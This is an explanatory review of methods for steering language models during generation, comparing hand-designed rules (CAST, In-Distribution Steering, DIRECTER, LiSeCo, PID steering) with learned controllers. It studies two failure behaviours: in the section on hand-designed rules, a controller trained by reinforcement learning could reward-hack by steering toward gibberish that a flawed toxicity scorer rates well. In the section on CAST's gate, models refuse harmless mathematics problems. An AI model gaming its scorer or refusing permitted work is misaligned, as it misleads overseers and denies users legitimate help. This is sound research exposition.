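# Learned and hand-designed controllers for steering language models during generation

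## What steering is and what a controller decides

Steering means changing what a language model writes by intervening while the model runs. Most steering methods add a vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it produces the next word. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a trained model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), and prompting, which changes the input. Steering changes neither, and an operator can remove the intervention at any time.

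The controller decides which intervention to apply, how strongly and when. It may be a constant that a researcher picked once, a short rule, or a second neural network that takes readings from the language model as it runs. Researchers disagree about whether training such a network improves on a constant or a rule.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector that leaves the last layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096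 numbers (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*).

The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they build up. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token and adds the result back to it, so the vector becomes the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. The paper calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer's attention block copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. Anything added to the stream, including a vector added by a researcher, stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so one addition at one layer can alter everything computed afterwards.

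### The steering equation

The basic update, in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

Suppose the stream held three numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), and that v = (0.6, 0, −0.8) is a direction associated with refusing a request. With α = 2, the update gives h′ = (3.2, −1, −1.1). Suppose also that this is the last layer and that the reply can start with only one of two tokens, "Sure" or "Sorry". The model scores each token by multiplying the stream, number by number, by that token's vector and adding the results. Let the vector for "Sure" be (1, 0, 1) and the one for "Sorry" be (1, 0, −1). Before steering, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, which softmax converts to 73% for "Sure" and 27%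 for "Sorry". After steering, they are 2.1 and 4.3, or 10% and 90%. With α = −2, the update moves the stream in the opposite direction, and the probability of "Sure" rises to over 98%.

How far has the model moved? The usual measure is KL divergence. For each token, take its steered probability p′, multiply by the logarithm of p′ divided by the unsteered probability p, and sum over the vocabulary:

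KL = Σ p′ log(p′/p)

In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.89, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when steering puts probability on tokens to which the unsteered model gave little. Swapping p and p′ gives a different value (here 1.13), so the order matters. KL divergence measures how much steering changed the distribution, not whether the change was an improvement.

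The strength α must be chosen carefully because a larger α does not always have a larger effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that as α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens belonging to it, so there is a middle range of α where the intended behaviour appears and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The α at which a token peaks depends on the context. The proof assumes that no two concepts share tokens, which is far from true of real language, but they also checked the predictions on eleven language models.

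### Where the vector comes from

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a method that needs very little compute. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. The result from a single pair is very noisy because the two prompts differ in more than the property of interest.

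Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean activation at the letter in the first set minus the mean in the second:

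v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

Here n is the number of pairs and a( ) is the activation at the chosen layer. The two members of a pair differ only in the letter, so most of the shared content cancels. The result is the difference-in-means vector, and most of the methods discussed below use it or a close variant. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect, which was the 13th in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They added the vector at every token after the prompt. Asked whether people should eat only dessert, the model called it a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added and declined to recommend the diet when it was subtracted.

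The recipe works better for some behaviours than for others. On multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with a multiplier of +1 and 0.42 with −1. For sycophancy the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy. Larger multipliers made free-form text worse.

Another source of directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation h as a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active at once, and then to rebuild h from that list. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active entries:

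‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the residual stream, and b is a constant offset. The function Ω measures how much of z is active, and λ sets how strongly that activity is penalized. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that without the penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything, while too heavy a penalty loses information. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes that some SAEs train on a KL divergence instead of the squared error. This divergence compares the model's original output with its output when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one.

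An entry of z, called a feature, often matches something a person can name. Adding its column to the stream applies the steering equation with that column as v. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, however, that a feature can be useful for control even when the account of what it does inside the model is wrong, and that an inactive feature does not prove the information is absent.

### What a controller can choose

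A controller must measure the model's state before it can adapt the steering. It often does this with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns, for example, the probability that the text is toxic. A probe can accurately detect a property that the model itself doesn't use, so changing the activations the probe reads may not steer the model effectively.

A controller can choose the steering direction. *IDEEA* (2026) does this without training. It sorts example activations into clusters beforehand and, at run time, can apply the vector for the cluster nearest to the current activation. Other methods hold the direction fixed and vary the strength. According to *PIXEL* (2025), Adaptive Activation Steering uses trained probes to scale the strength up or down. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps a difference-in-means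 direction at each layer and trains a small gate to set how much of it to add.

The best layer also varies from prompt to prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *Where to Steer* that it was on average 3.8 layers away from the best single layer for all prompts in a 32-layer model, and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer one. They trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. A controller that works through an SAE picks a feature instead of a layer. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), a network selects one of about 16,000 features at every token.

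A controller can also decide when to steer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a classifier on the model's activations to detect when a reply is drifting from the desired behaviour. The system then deletes the last few tokens and regenerates them with steering on, at a strength proportional to the drift.

The intervention can also be a written instruction rather than a vector. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the controller to supervise agents, meaning language models that work through long tasks with tools such as web search. The controller receives the goal and the record of the work so far, and either lets the agent continue or writes it an instruction. This counts as steering because the agent's weights stay frozen, though it has little in common with adding numbers to a residual stream.

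### Two questions that are easy to run together

A steering method is adaptive if its intervention depends on the model's current state, and learned if the mapping from state to intervention comes from training instead of being written by hand. Papers often use the two words interchangeably, but existing methods include ones that are adaptive, learned, both, or neither.

Panickssery and colleagues steer with contrastive vectors that are hand-designed and constant. A fixed procedure computes each vector from averages over data, with no training to adjust it against a score, and the steering is the same for every prompt.

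Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering, is hand-designed and depends on the model's state. It adds a refusal vector only when the similarity between the current activations and those of a chosen class of prompts passes a threshold. The method is near the border between hand-designed and learned controllers, because the reference pattern comes from example prompts and a grid search sets the threshold. People wrote the form of the rule by hand, which is to turn steering on or off by comparing one similarity score with one threshold.

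*Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) describes a learned controller that depends on the state. A small network takes in activations at the last token of the prompt and outputs a strength s, and a weight w for each layer. The update at a layer is the product of s, that layer's w, a global constant and a fixed refusal direction. Training pushes s towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on benign ones. The layer weights come from the same hidden units as s and vary with the prompt, but they don't enter the loss and no labels are used to train them, so one output of a controller can be learned while another is not. This controller reads the activations once, at the end of the prompt, whereas Cho and colleagues' network makes a new choice at each token.

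*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tests the remaining case, a learned constant. It used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector at one layer while the model's own weights stayed frozen. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the vector closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and the fully trained one. Most of its effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt, without the vector, recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. On a Llama model that always chose its most probable token, starting the answer with "Step" did better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues think this is because a last-layer vector "cannot condition its influence on position", so it keeps disturbing later tokens.

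A learned constant vector is therefore not a learned controller, because training fixes the vector and nothing about the running model can change it afterward. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a less obvious case. It uses a handful of examples of a task to search for a good mixture of several concept vectors. The paper describes this as composing vectors dynamically, but the method then uses the same mixture for every input of that task. A gain from either method is evidence that training can find a good direction, not about whether choosing interventions state by state helps.

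Vectors of this kind are closely related to adapters, which are small sets of trained parameters attached to a frozen model. The best known adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA update to it has only 65,536. ReFT trains a similarly compact edit to the activations instead of the weights, so Ostermann and colleagues list it as a steering method. Both kinds of adapter multiply the activations that pass through them, so their effect varies with the input, and the line between an adapter and a learned controller is not sharp.

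### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Training on labels, as Hegazy and colleagues do, requires knowing the right intervention for each example. Often nobody knows it, and only a score for the finished text is available. Reinforcement learning is a way to train on such scores. OpenAI's introduction to its key concepts, *Part 1*, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, which may be incomplete, and takes an action. The environment changes, and a number called the reward measures how good the situation is. The policy is the function that picks an action from an observation.

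In steering, the controller is the agent and the language model is its environment. The state is everything that determines what the model will do next, the observation is the part of the state that the controller receives, and the action is an intervention. In Shen and colleagues' system, the controller can either pass or send an instruction, and it receives a reward only when the task ends.

A policy gradient is a rule for improving a policy from rewards. Sinii and colleagues write theirs as

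∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where x is a prompt, y a sampled completion, r its reward, b the average reward over completions of the same prompt, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy assigns to y. The gradient ∇J says how to change the trainable numbers so as to raise the expected reward J. They sampled 16 completions per prompt. If four are correct and earn a reward of 1, then b = 0.25, each correct completion gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the correct ones more likely. In their experiment the policy is the language model together with its vector. When the policy is a separate controller, y stands for the interventions it chose. Cho and colleagues train theirs with PPO, a widely used version that limits how far any single update can move the policy.

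Their controller observes only part of the model's state, the residual stream of the current token at one layer. That vector is a running total, and many different sets of contributions can add up to the same total. The next token also depends on the residual streams of earlier tokens, from which attention copies information at every layer, and on what the remaining layers will do. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is only partly observed, but they treat the vector as the full state. They argue that one layer retains most of the information about the preceding text, and they report that this works well enough in practice. Even if the vector contains all the information, a small policy network may not be able to extract it. The network in *Guiding Giants* takes activations from the last third of the layers, but also only at a single token.

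## The case for hand-designed rules

A hand-designed rule has few parameters to tune. After choosing a vector and a layer, an engineer using fixed steering has only the strength to set. The rule of always picking the SAE feature most active at the current token also has one parameter. More elaborate rules have three or four, while even a small neural network that reads a 4,096-number activation has thousands. Most of the case for rules follows from this difference. A modest validation set is enough to choose three parameters. An engineer can also work out beforehand what the rule will do to any given activation, and for some rules can prove a limit on its effect.

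Hand-designed rules are less prone to reward hacking than controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning optimizes a controller against a scorer, and the scores can be wrong. If a toxicity classifier gives low scores to gibberish, for example, the trained controller may steer the model toward gibberish. Errors in the scorer can't shape a rule written before anyone saw the scores, although choosing the rule's settings by score brings back a little of this risk.

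None of this shows that rules steer well. The strong version of the view also makes the empirical claim that training adds little once a formula uses the right quantity from the running model. Most of the evidence compares rules with fixed steering, so it can show directly that adapting helps, but only indirectly that learning to adapt is unnecessary.

### A constant strength

The simplest rule is a constant α chosen on validation data, and theory says a good deal about how to choose it. Besides the rise and fall of single tokens, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved two results about totals in their simplified transformer. The combined probability of all the target concept's tokens climbs along an S-shaped curve as α grows. The cost, near α = 0, grows with the square of α:

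ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

CE is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a higher value means worse prediction. V is computed from each token's average log probability after contexts that show the concept minus its average after contexts that do not. It is the variance of that difference over the tokens the model might produce next, averaged over contexts. The formula has no linear term, so any steering makes average prediction worse, but a small α raises CE very little. Halving a small α cuts the increase to a quarter.

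At the other extreme, αv is so large that the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote. This happens because a transformer rescales the residual stream before computing its output, which makes everything else in the stream negligible compared with αv.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these curves on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and coding. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, had another language model judge whether the concept was present, and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. The S-shape mostly held, but it failed for some layers and concepts where punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

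Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to choose the steering strength α in two steps. They first find the largest strength at which the output has not yet degenerated. They then search below it for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set limit. This procedure is about as easy to check as any in steering, because it searches over a single number whose effect has a known shape. However, token probabilities peak at different strengths in different contexts, so they themselves suggest choosing α to suit the prompt.

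### A gate on the prompt

A refusal vector at constant strength makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, adds a switch based on similarity to example prompts. With h as the activation and c as the condition vector that represents those prompts, it steers only if

cos(h, c) > θ

at a chosen layer. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Depending on the model, the inequality may run the other way, so the gate has three settings: the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the comparison. When the gate opens, the model gets the ordinary refusal vector at the ordinary constant strength. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which re-implemented CAST, notes that the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. The gate therefore cannot react if a reply goes wrong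 halfway through.

With CAST, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones, according to *Literature Review*, jeybird248's blog post about the CAST paper. Constant steering cannot produce that separation by itself. *PatchBench* (2026) gives its version of CAST the same refusal vector and strength as its unconditional steering, so comparing the two isolates the gate's effect. Hegazy and colleagues use CAST as a baseline for their trained gate, Weighted Activation Steering.

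The gate can also fail badly. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models steered with CAST scored 0% on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most mathematics prompts had similarities on the same side of the threshold as harmful prompts, so the gate opened and the model refused to solve them. *AlphaSteer* proposes a rival method, but it identifies a specific cause for the failure. A threshold set using harmful requests and everyday instructions can't be relied on for kinds of prompts that were in neither set. A trained gate could make the same mistake if it were trained on the same examples.

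### Strength from the position of the activation

In-Distribution Steering replaces the switch with a dial. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, first collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired. They compress these to a few dimensions, keeping 40% of the variance, and record the mean μ and covariance Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a compressed activation z from this cloud is

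d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

which measures distance in units of the cloud's own spread in each direction. At every token, the rule then applies the largest α for which the steered activation stays within a distance ε, where ε is large enough to cover 95% of the recorded examples. Squaring the condition turns it into a quadratic equation in α, so the rule needs no search at run time. If no α brings the activation inside the cloud, the rule uses the one that brings it closest.

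In one dimension, suppose the desired activations have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and ε = 2. An activation at 1 gets a push of 6 and an activation at 4 gets a push of 3, so both end at 7, the far edge of the cloud. The rule is designed to steer hard, and the edge of the cloud limits how far it pushes.

Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with constant multipliers of 1 and 1.5 on six models from 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of bad answers that steering corrects. When steering does harm, the score is minus the share of good answers it spoils. Over seven multiple-choice and classification datasets, In-Distribution Steering had a higher average score than both constants on every model. It averaged 0.70 on Gemma-2-2B against 0.43 for the better constant, and 0.29 against 0.22 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was wider in free text. When the target was a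 preference for immediate over delayed rewards, In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.52 across the six models, against 0.05 and 0.09 for the constants. Perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict and is lower for fluent text, was 3.9 with In-Distribution Steering and 3.6 with the constant of 1.

These constants were weak baselines, however. In that free-text test on Gemma-2-2B, the rule's strength averaged 0.33 over all layers and tokens, about four times the 0.08 average for the constant of 1. Nobody had tuned the constants to match the rule's average strength, so some of the gain may come from steering more rather than from steering each input differently.

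### A check on the next token

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) introduces DIRECTER, a method for making a model follow instructions about format and content, such as wrapping a reply in quotation marks. DIRECTER first applies a strong intervention, then weakens it if the result looks wrong. The intervention multiplies the attention keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 rather than adding a vector. Keys are the vectors used to compute how much later tokens attend to earlier ones.

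At each step the model computes its next-token probabilities twice, without steering (p) and with it. The rule accepts the steered result if

p(steered top token) ≥ β · p(unsteered top token)

with β = 0.5. If the unsteered model gives its favourite token 40%, the steered favourite passes if the unsteered model gave it at least 20%. If it fails, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers, dropping those with the least influence on the model's attention, and tries again. A 32-layer model goes through 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 before giving up and using the unsteered token. When the unsteered model's second choice is already below the limit, no different token could pass, so the rule skips the steered computation.

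Because Kang and Kim always take the most likely token after steering, this rule guarantees that each token in the text is at least half as probable under the unsteered model as that model's top choice at that point. The limit applies to each token separately, so small departures can compound. Over ten tokens, the product of these ratios can fall to 1 in 1,024.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIRECTER raised the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied from 73.5% to 78.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Kang and Kim also tested versions that steered a fixed number of layers throughout. Steering one or two layers helped slightly, steering more made accuracy fall steeply, and no fixed number came close to the adaptive rule. Constant steering can improve formatting while making answers worse, as a test that combined grade-school mathematics with formatting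 demands showed. Without steering, the model got the format right 79.2% of the time and the answer right 82.7% of the time. Even after tuning, PASTA, an older method that suppresses attention to everything except the instruction, scored 98.9% on format but only 62.7% on answers. DIRECTER scored 99.1% on format and 86.9% on answers. A few worked examples in the prompt did about as well on this test, at 98.9% and 87.1%, but did worse than DIRECTER on the other benchmarks.

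Control experiments help show where DIRECTER's gain comes from. Accuracy on IFEval, averaged over prompt-level and instruction-level scores, was 77.5% without steering and 81.8% with DIRECTER. Choosing the layers at random gave 80.2%, and scaling random prompt tokens instead of the instruction gave 79.2%, with a spread of 1.1 points. The check seems to make even a poorly targeted intervention fairly harmless, but it cannot choose the target. In these experiments, someone had to mark which part of the prompt was the instruction.

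### The smallest push that satisfies a constraint

The most mathematical of these rules asks for the least change that puts the activation where the designer wants it. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear probe w at each layer to predict, say, how toxic a text is. The probe's score is σ(w·h), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The designer sets a maximum score p. The rule looks for the shortest vector that, added to h, brings the score down to p, and this problem has an exact solution:

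h′ = h + [(ln(p/(1−p)) − w·h) / ‖w‖²] w, if σ(w·h) > p

h′ = h, otherwise

This is the steering equation with w as the vector and α set by a formula. Take h = (2, −1, 0.5) again, with w = (1, 0, 2) and p = 0.5. Then w·h = 3, which gives a score of 95%, and ‖w‖² = 5. The logarithm is zero at p = 0.5, so α = −3/5 and h′ = (1.4, −1, −0.7). Now w·h′ = 0 and the score is 50%. The rule would leave an activation that already scored 40% unchanged, whereas fixed steering would shift it as much as any other. A minimum score works the same way, except that the rule raises scores that fall below it.

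The guarantee holds by construction at each steered layer, and Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed it for targets ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. But it applies to the probe's output, and would extend to the text only if the probe were right about every activation the model can reach, which they say is rarely true in practice. Lowering the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative continuations, but even extreme limits did not eliminate them. The rule also solves for each layer separately, because optimizing all layers together would require heavy computation at every step and might still not find the optimum.

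The tests covered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The unsteered model had continued half of the prompts in a toxic or negative way. The comparison included ActAdd, which adds a constant vector, and AcT, which learns a map from the activations of undesired text to those of desired text. For negative sentiment, LiSeCo did better than ActAdd on both sentiment and fluency and about as well as AcT. For toxicity, it was competitive with the other methods and kept perplexity close to the unsteered model's. It was nearly perfect at switching from English to Spanish.

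The Spanish task also shows how reliable a probe is on unfamiliar text. On new prompts of the familiar kind, a language classifier gave Gemma's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. That fell to 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on computer code, with Gemma often producing French or Portuguese instead. Llama and Mistral scored about 0.99 on poems and parliamentary proceedings, and 0.89 and 0.93 respectively on code. All three models used the same formula, so the difference comes from the probes and from how each model responds to being steered along them.

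### PID Steering and the word "feedback"

Engineers have used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control for a century, in everything from factories to aircraft. A PID controller measures the gap between a target and the current state and adds three corrections. The proportional term depends on the gap now, the integral term on the sum of past gaps, and the derivative term on how fast the gap is changing. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the formula to steering, with layers taking the place of moments in time:

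u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here u(k) is the steering vector at layer k, the sum runs over the earlier layers, and K_p, K_i and K_d are constants called gains. The gap r(k) is the difference-in-means vector between desired and undesired examples at layer k.

With the proportional term alone, a gap can remain permanently. Suppose the gap starts at 1, each layer's correction removes half of it, and the layer's own computation adds 0.2 back. The gap goes 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and settles at 0.4, where the correction removes as much as the layer adds. Engineers call this remaining gap a steady-state error, and raising K_p shrinks it but does not remove it.

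The integral term does remove the remaining gap here. As long as any gap remains, the sum keeps growing and so does the push. But the sum is still large when the gap reaches zero, so the correction carries on past the target, which is called overshoot. With K_i = 0.1 in the example, the gap is almost zero after five layers, reaches −0.09 after eight and then slowly returns towards zero. The derivative term reduces this overshoot. While the gap is shrinking fast, r(k) − r(k−1) is negative, so the term reduces the push before the gap closes. Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern both in a 150-layer network with random weights and in Qwen2.5-3B. The proportional controller levelled off above zero, the integral term brought the gap to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

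In the version used against toxicity, the controller adds the same vectors for every prompt. These vectors are computed during calibration, which starts at the first layer. Calibration averages activations over the training examples, computes u, steers the undesired examples with it, and passes the result to the next layer, where it measures the remaining gap. This produces one vector per layer. Feedback acts only on averages during calibration, so at run time this is fixed steering with more carefully built vectors. A different update can use the same vectors to remove each activation's component along them. The size of that change varies with the activation, but it would do so without any PID terms.

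The results therefore concern how to compute a better fixed steering vector. On Llama3-8B, a classifier flagged 5.80% of responses to 1,000 prompts as toxic without steering and 1.82% with Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive vector. The same layer-by-layer calibration without the integral and derivative terms lowered the rate to 1.21%, and full PID lowered it to 0.72%. The last two figures varied by 0.41 and 0.49 points over ten runs, so much of the improvement seems to come from calibrating layer by layer, and the contribution of the extra terms is less certain. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.3% to 64.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also steered an image generator towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. At medium strengths, PID produced more of the style than calibration without the extra terms, but the images matched their descriptions slightly less well.

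### Closed-loop control in robot models

Unlike PID Steering, a method for robots closes the loop over time, so each intervention depends on what the robot arm has just done. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) steers ten neurons associated with motion in a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the arm's movements. At every timestep, the method subtracts the arm's measured height or speed from a target and puts the difference through the PID formula. The result sets the activation of those neurons, within limits of 0 and 20.

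They tested the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA on four sets of simulated tasks. Without steering, it completed 71.4% of them. A constant steering strength of 20 cut this to 27.4% when the aim was to raise the arm and to 1.8% when the aim was to speed it up, while PID kept it at 71.0% and 72.5%. But PID often preserved success by hardly steering. In one set of tasks, the arm's average height rose only from 1.056 to 1.058 metres, and its average speed fell slightly. The comparison with a constant of 20 is also unfair, because smaller constants did much better. For height, a constant of 10 gave 71.3% success averaged over the four sets, within half a point of PID. For speed, a constant of 10 gave 57.9%, and only a constant of 5 came close to PID, at 71.6%.

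A second benchmark, BridgeData V2, gives clearer support for adjusting steering in response to the arm. The researchers measured steering by summing how far and how long the arm stayed above a threshold height. PID raised this measure from 39.2 to 47.3 and completed 46% of tasks. The constant of 20 produced nearly the same steering, at 48.0, but completed 12.5% of tasks.

Babu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a controller for each task. These controllers did better than PID, with 73.9% success for height and 76.1% for speed on the first benchmark. Their training started from the outputs of the hand-designed PID controller, which helped in this case. When training started from random settings instead, success fell from 75% to 65%, below the unsteered model.

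A language model has no directly measurable quantity like the arm's height. The closest substitute is the output of a probe or classifier run on unfinished text, and a controller that uses this output as feedback also responds to its errors.

### A timetable for diffusion models

A rule can also vary steering over time without measuring anything during generation. Diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) trained SAEs on four such models, which used up to 1,024 steps, and tracked when the features for an attribute became active. In a small model called MDLM, half of the growth in topic features came in the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23% of the steps to reach the same point. Constant steering is therefore often applied at steps where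 the attribute has already formed or has not begun to form.

Their schedule divides the steps into blocks and sets

α(b) = α · f(b) / max f

where f(b) is the share of an attribute's feature growth that falls in block b. A budget argument explains why this should help. Suppose steering at step t yields an effect s_t per unit of strength, at a cost of ½c_t α_t². The quadratic cost is the same form that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for cross-entropy. The cheapest way to reach a given total effect is to make α_t proportional to s_t/c_t. If an attribute responds in only one of four equally costly steps, putting everything into that step doubles the effect for the same cost. If it responds equally in all four, the schedule gains nothing.

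In tests on MDLM that steered one attribute at a time, the constant and the schedule raised classifier confidence in the target from 34.2% to almost the same level, 89.5% and 89.1%. Perplexity was 86.3 with the constant and 59.7 with the schedule. In other models the schedule gave up some control. On SEDD, another small model, the schedule reached 89.1% confidence with a perplexity of 48.9, while the constant reached 97.7% with a perplexity of 83.8. Over all four models, the schedule had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons at equal confidence, but higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons at equal quality, so its advantage is in text quality rather than in how far it can steer.

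In three of the four models, attributes with more concentrated growth gained more, as the budget argument implies. The exception was DREAM, which forms all its attributes late and at about the same time. Zhou and colleagues compute the schedule in advance from averages, so two texts steered towards the same attribute get the same schedule, even if one of them already has the attribute.

### Tuning the rules

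Critics can object that all these rules are actually trained, because their thresholds, gains and vectors come from data. The table shows how much of each rule comes from data and what inputs it uses during generation.

| Rule | Reads while running | Settings to choose | Fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | nothing | strength, layer | steering vector |
| CAST | the prompt, once | strength, check layer, threshold, direction | steering and condition vectors |
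| In-Distribution Steering | activations at every token | distance limit, variance kept, layer cut-off | steering vectors, mean and covariance |
| DIRECTER | next-token probabilities | key multiplier, β | nothing |
| LiSeCo | activations at every token | allowed scores, layers | one probe per layer |
| PID Steering | nothing | three gains, strength | one vector per layer |
| Diffusion schedule | the step number | strength, number of blocks | SAEs, features, timetable |

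The objection is strong for LiSeCo, whose probes for toxicity and sentiment were each trained on 24,000 labelled texts. It also applies to CAST, which its developers, Lee and colleagues, call highly sensitive to its settings. *C-ΔΘ* searched the first 15 layers for the best gate, and *PatchBench* tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. Combining those layers and thresholds with two directions of comparison gives about 30,000 candidate gates. Nguyen and colleagues also swept their three gains and found that a high K_i with a low K_p made steering unstable.

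Defenders can reply that three settings leave little room to overfit a dataset, and that researchers can plot how performance changes with each one. Some of the rules hardly need tuning. Kang and Kim used one multiplier and one β for every benchmark. Performance stayed stable for multipliers from 10 to 100,000, and every β they tested beat no steering. Vogels and colleagues kept the same three settings across all their models and datasets. A rule with the right shape can also make its remaining setting easier to choose. In the diffusion experiments, using one strength for all seven tasks lowered confidence by an average of 0.2 to 1.2 points with the schedule, depending on the model, and by 1.4 to 9.2 points with constant steering.

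The reply is weaker when the rule has the wrong form. If mathematics problems and harmful requests are equally similar to CAST's condition vector, no threshold will separate them, however much data goes into choosing it. The gate would need a second condition vector with its own threshold, and perhaps a third for the next kind of prompt it misclassifies. Each addition is easy to understand, but after enough of them the rule becomes a classifier fitted by hand.

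## The case for a learned controller

If adding conditions to a rule eventually turns it into a hand-fitted classifier, an engineer could train a classifier from the start. A mathematical argument for learning is that the best adaptive controller cannot do worse than the best constant one. Another argument is that training can find what a formula may miss, such as which of many decisions led to a good outcome, or how a model responds to a vector whose effect does not grow steadily with its strength.

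### What adapting is worth

Let o stand for what the controller observes, a for the intervention it picks and R for the score of the resulting text. Then

E_o[max_a E(R | o, a)] ≥ max_a E(R | a)

The left side is the expected score of a controller that picks the best intervention for each observation o, and the right side is the expected score of the best constant intervention. The left side cannot be smaller, because the controller could ignore o and always output the best constant. The difference is the most that a controller can gain by adapting to o.

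That difference may be zero. Adapting helps only if different states need different interventions and the controller can tell from the observation which state the model is in. A learned controller also needs a training signal that scores the better intervention higher, and enough data to detect the difference. Even then, the inequality doesn't guarantee that training will find the best controller. When Babu and colleagues trained robot controllers from random settings, success fell below the unsteered model's.

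Suppose half of all prompts are type A, say harmful requests, and half are type B, harmless ones. The steering vector promotes refusal, and the replies earn these average scores:

| Prompt type | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The best constant is 1, which scores 0.70. A controller that always identified the type correctly would use 2 for A and 0 for B, and would score (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. Adapting can therefore raise the score by at most 0.225.

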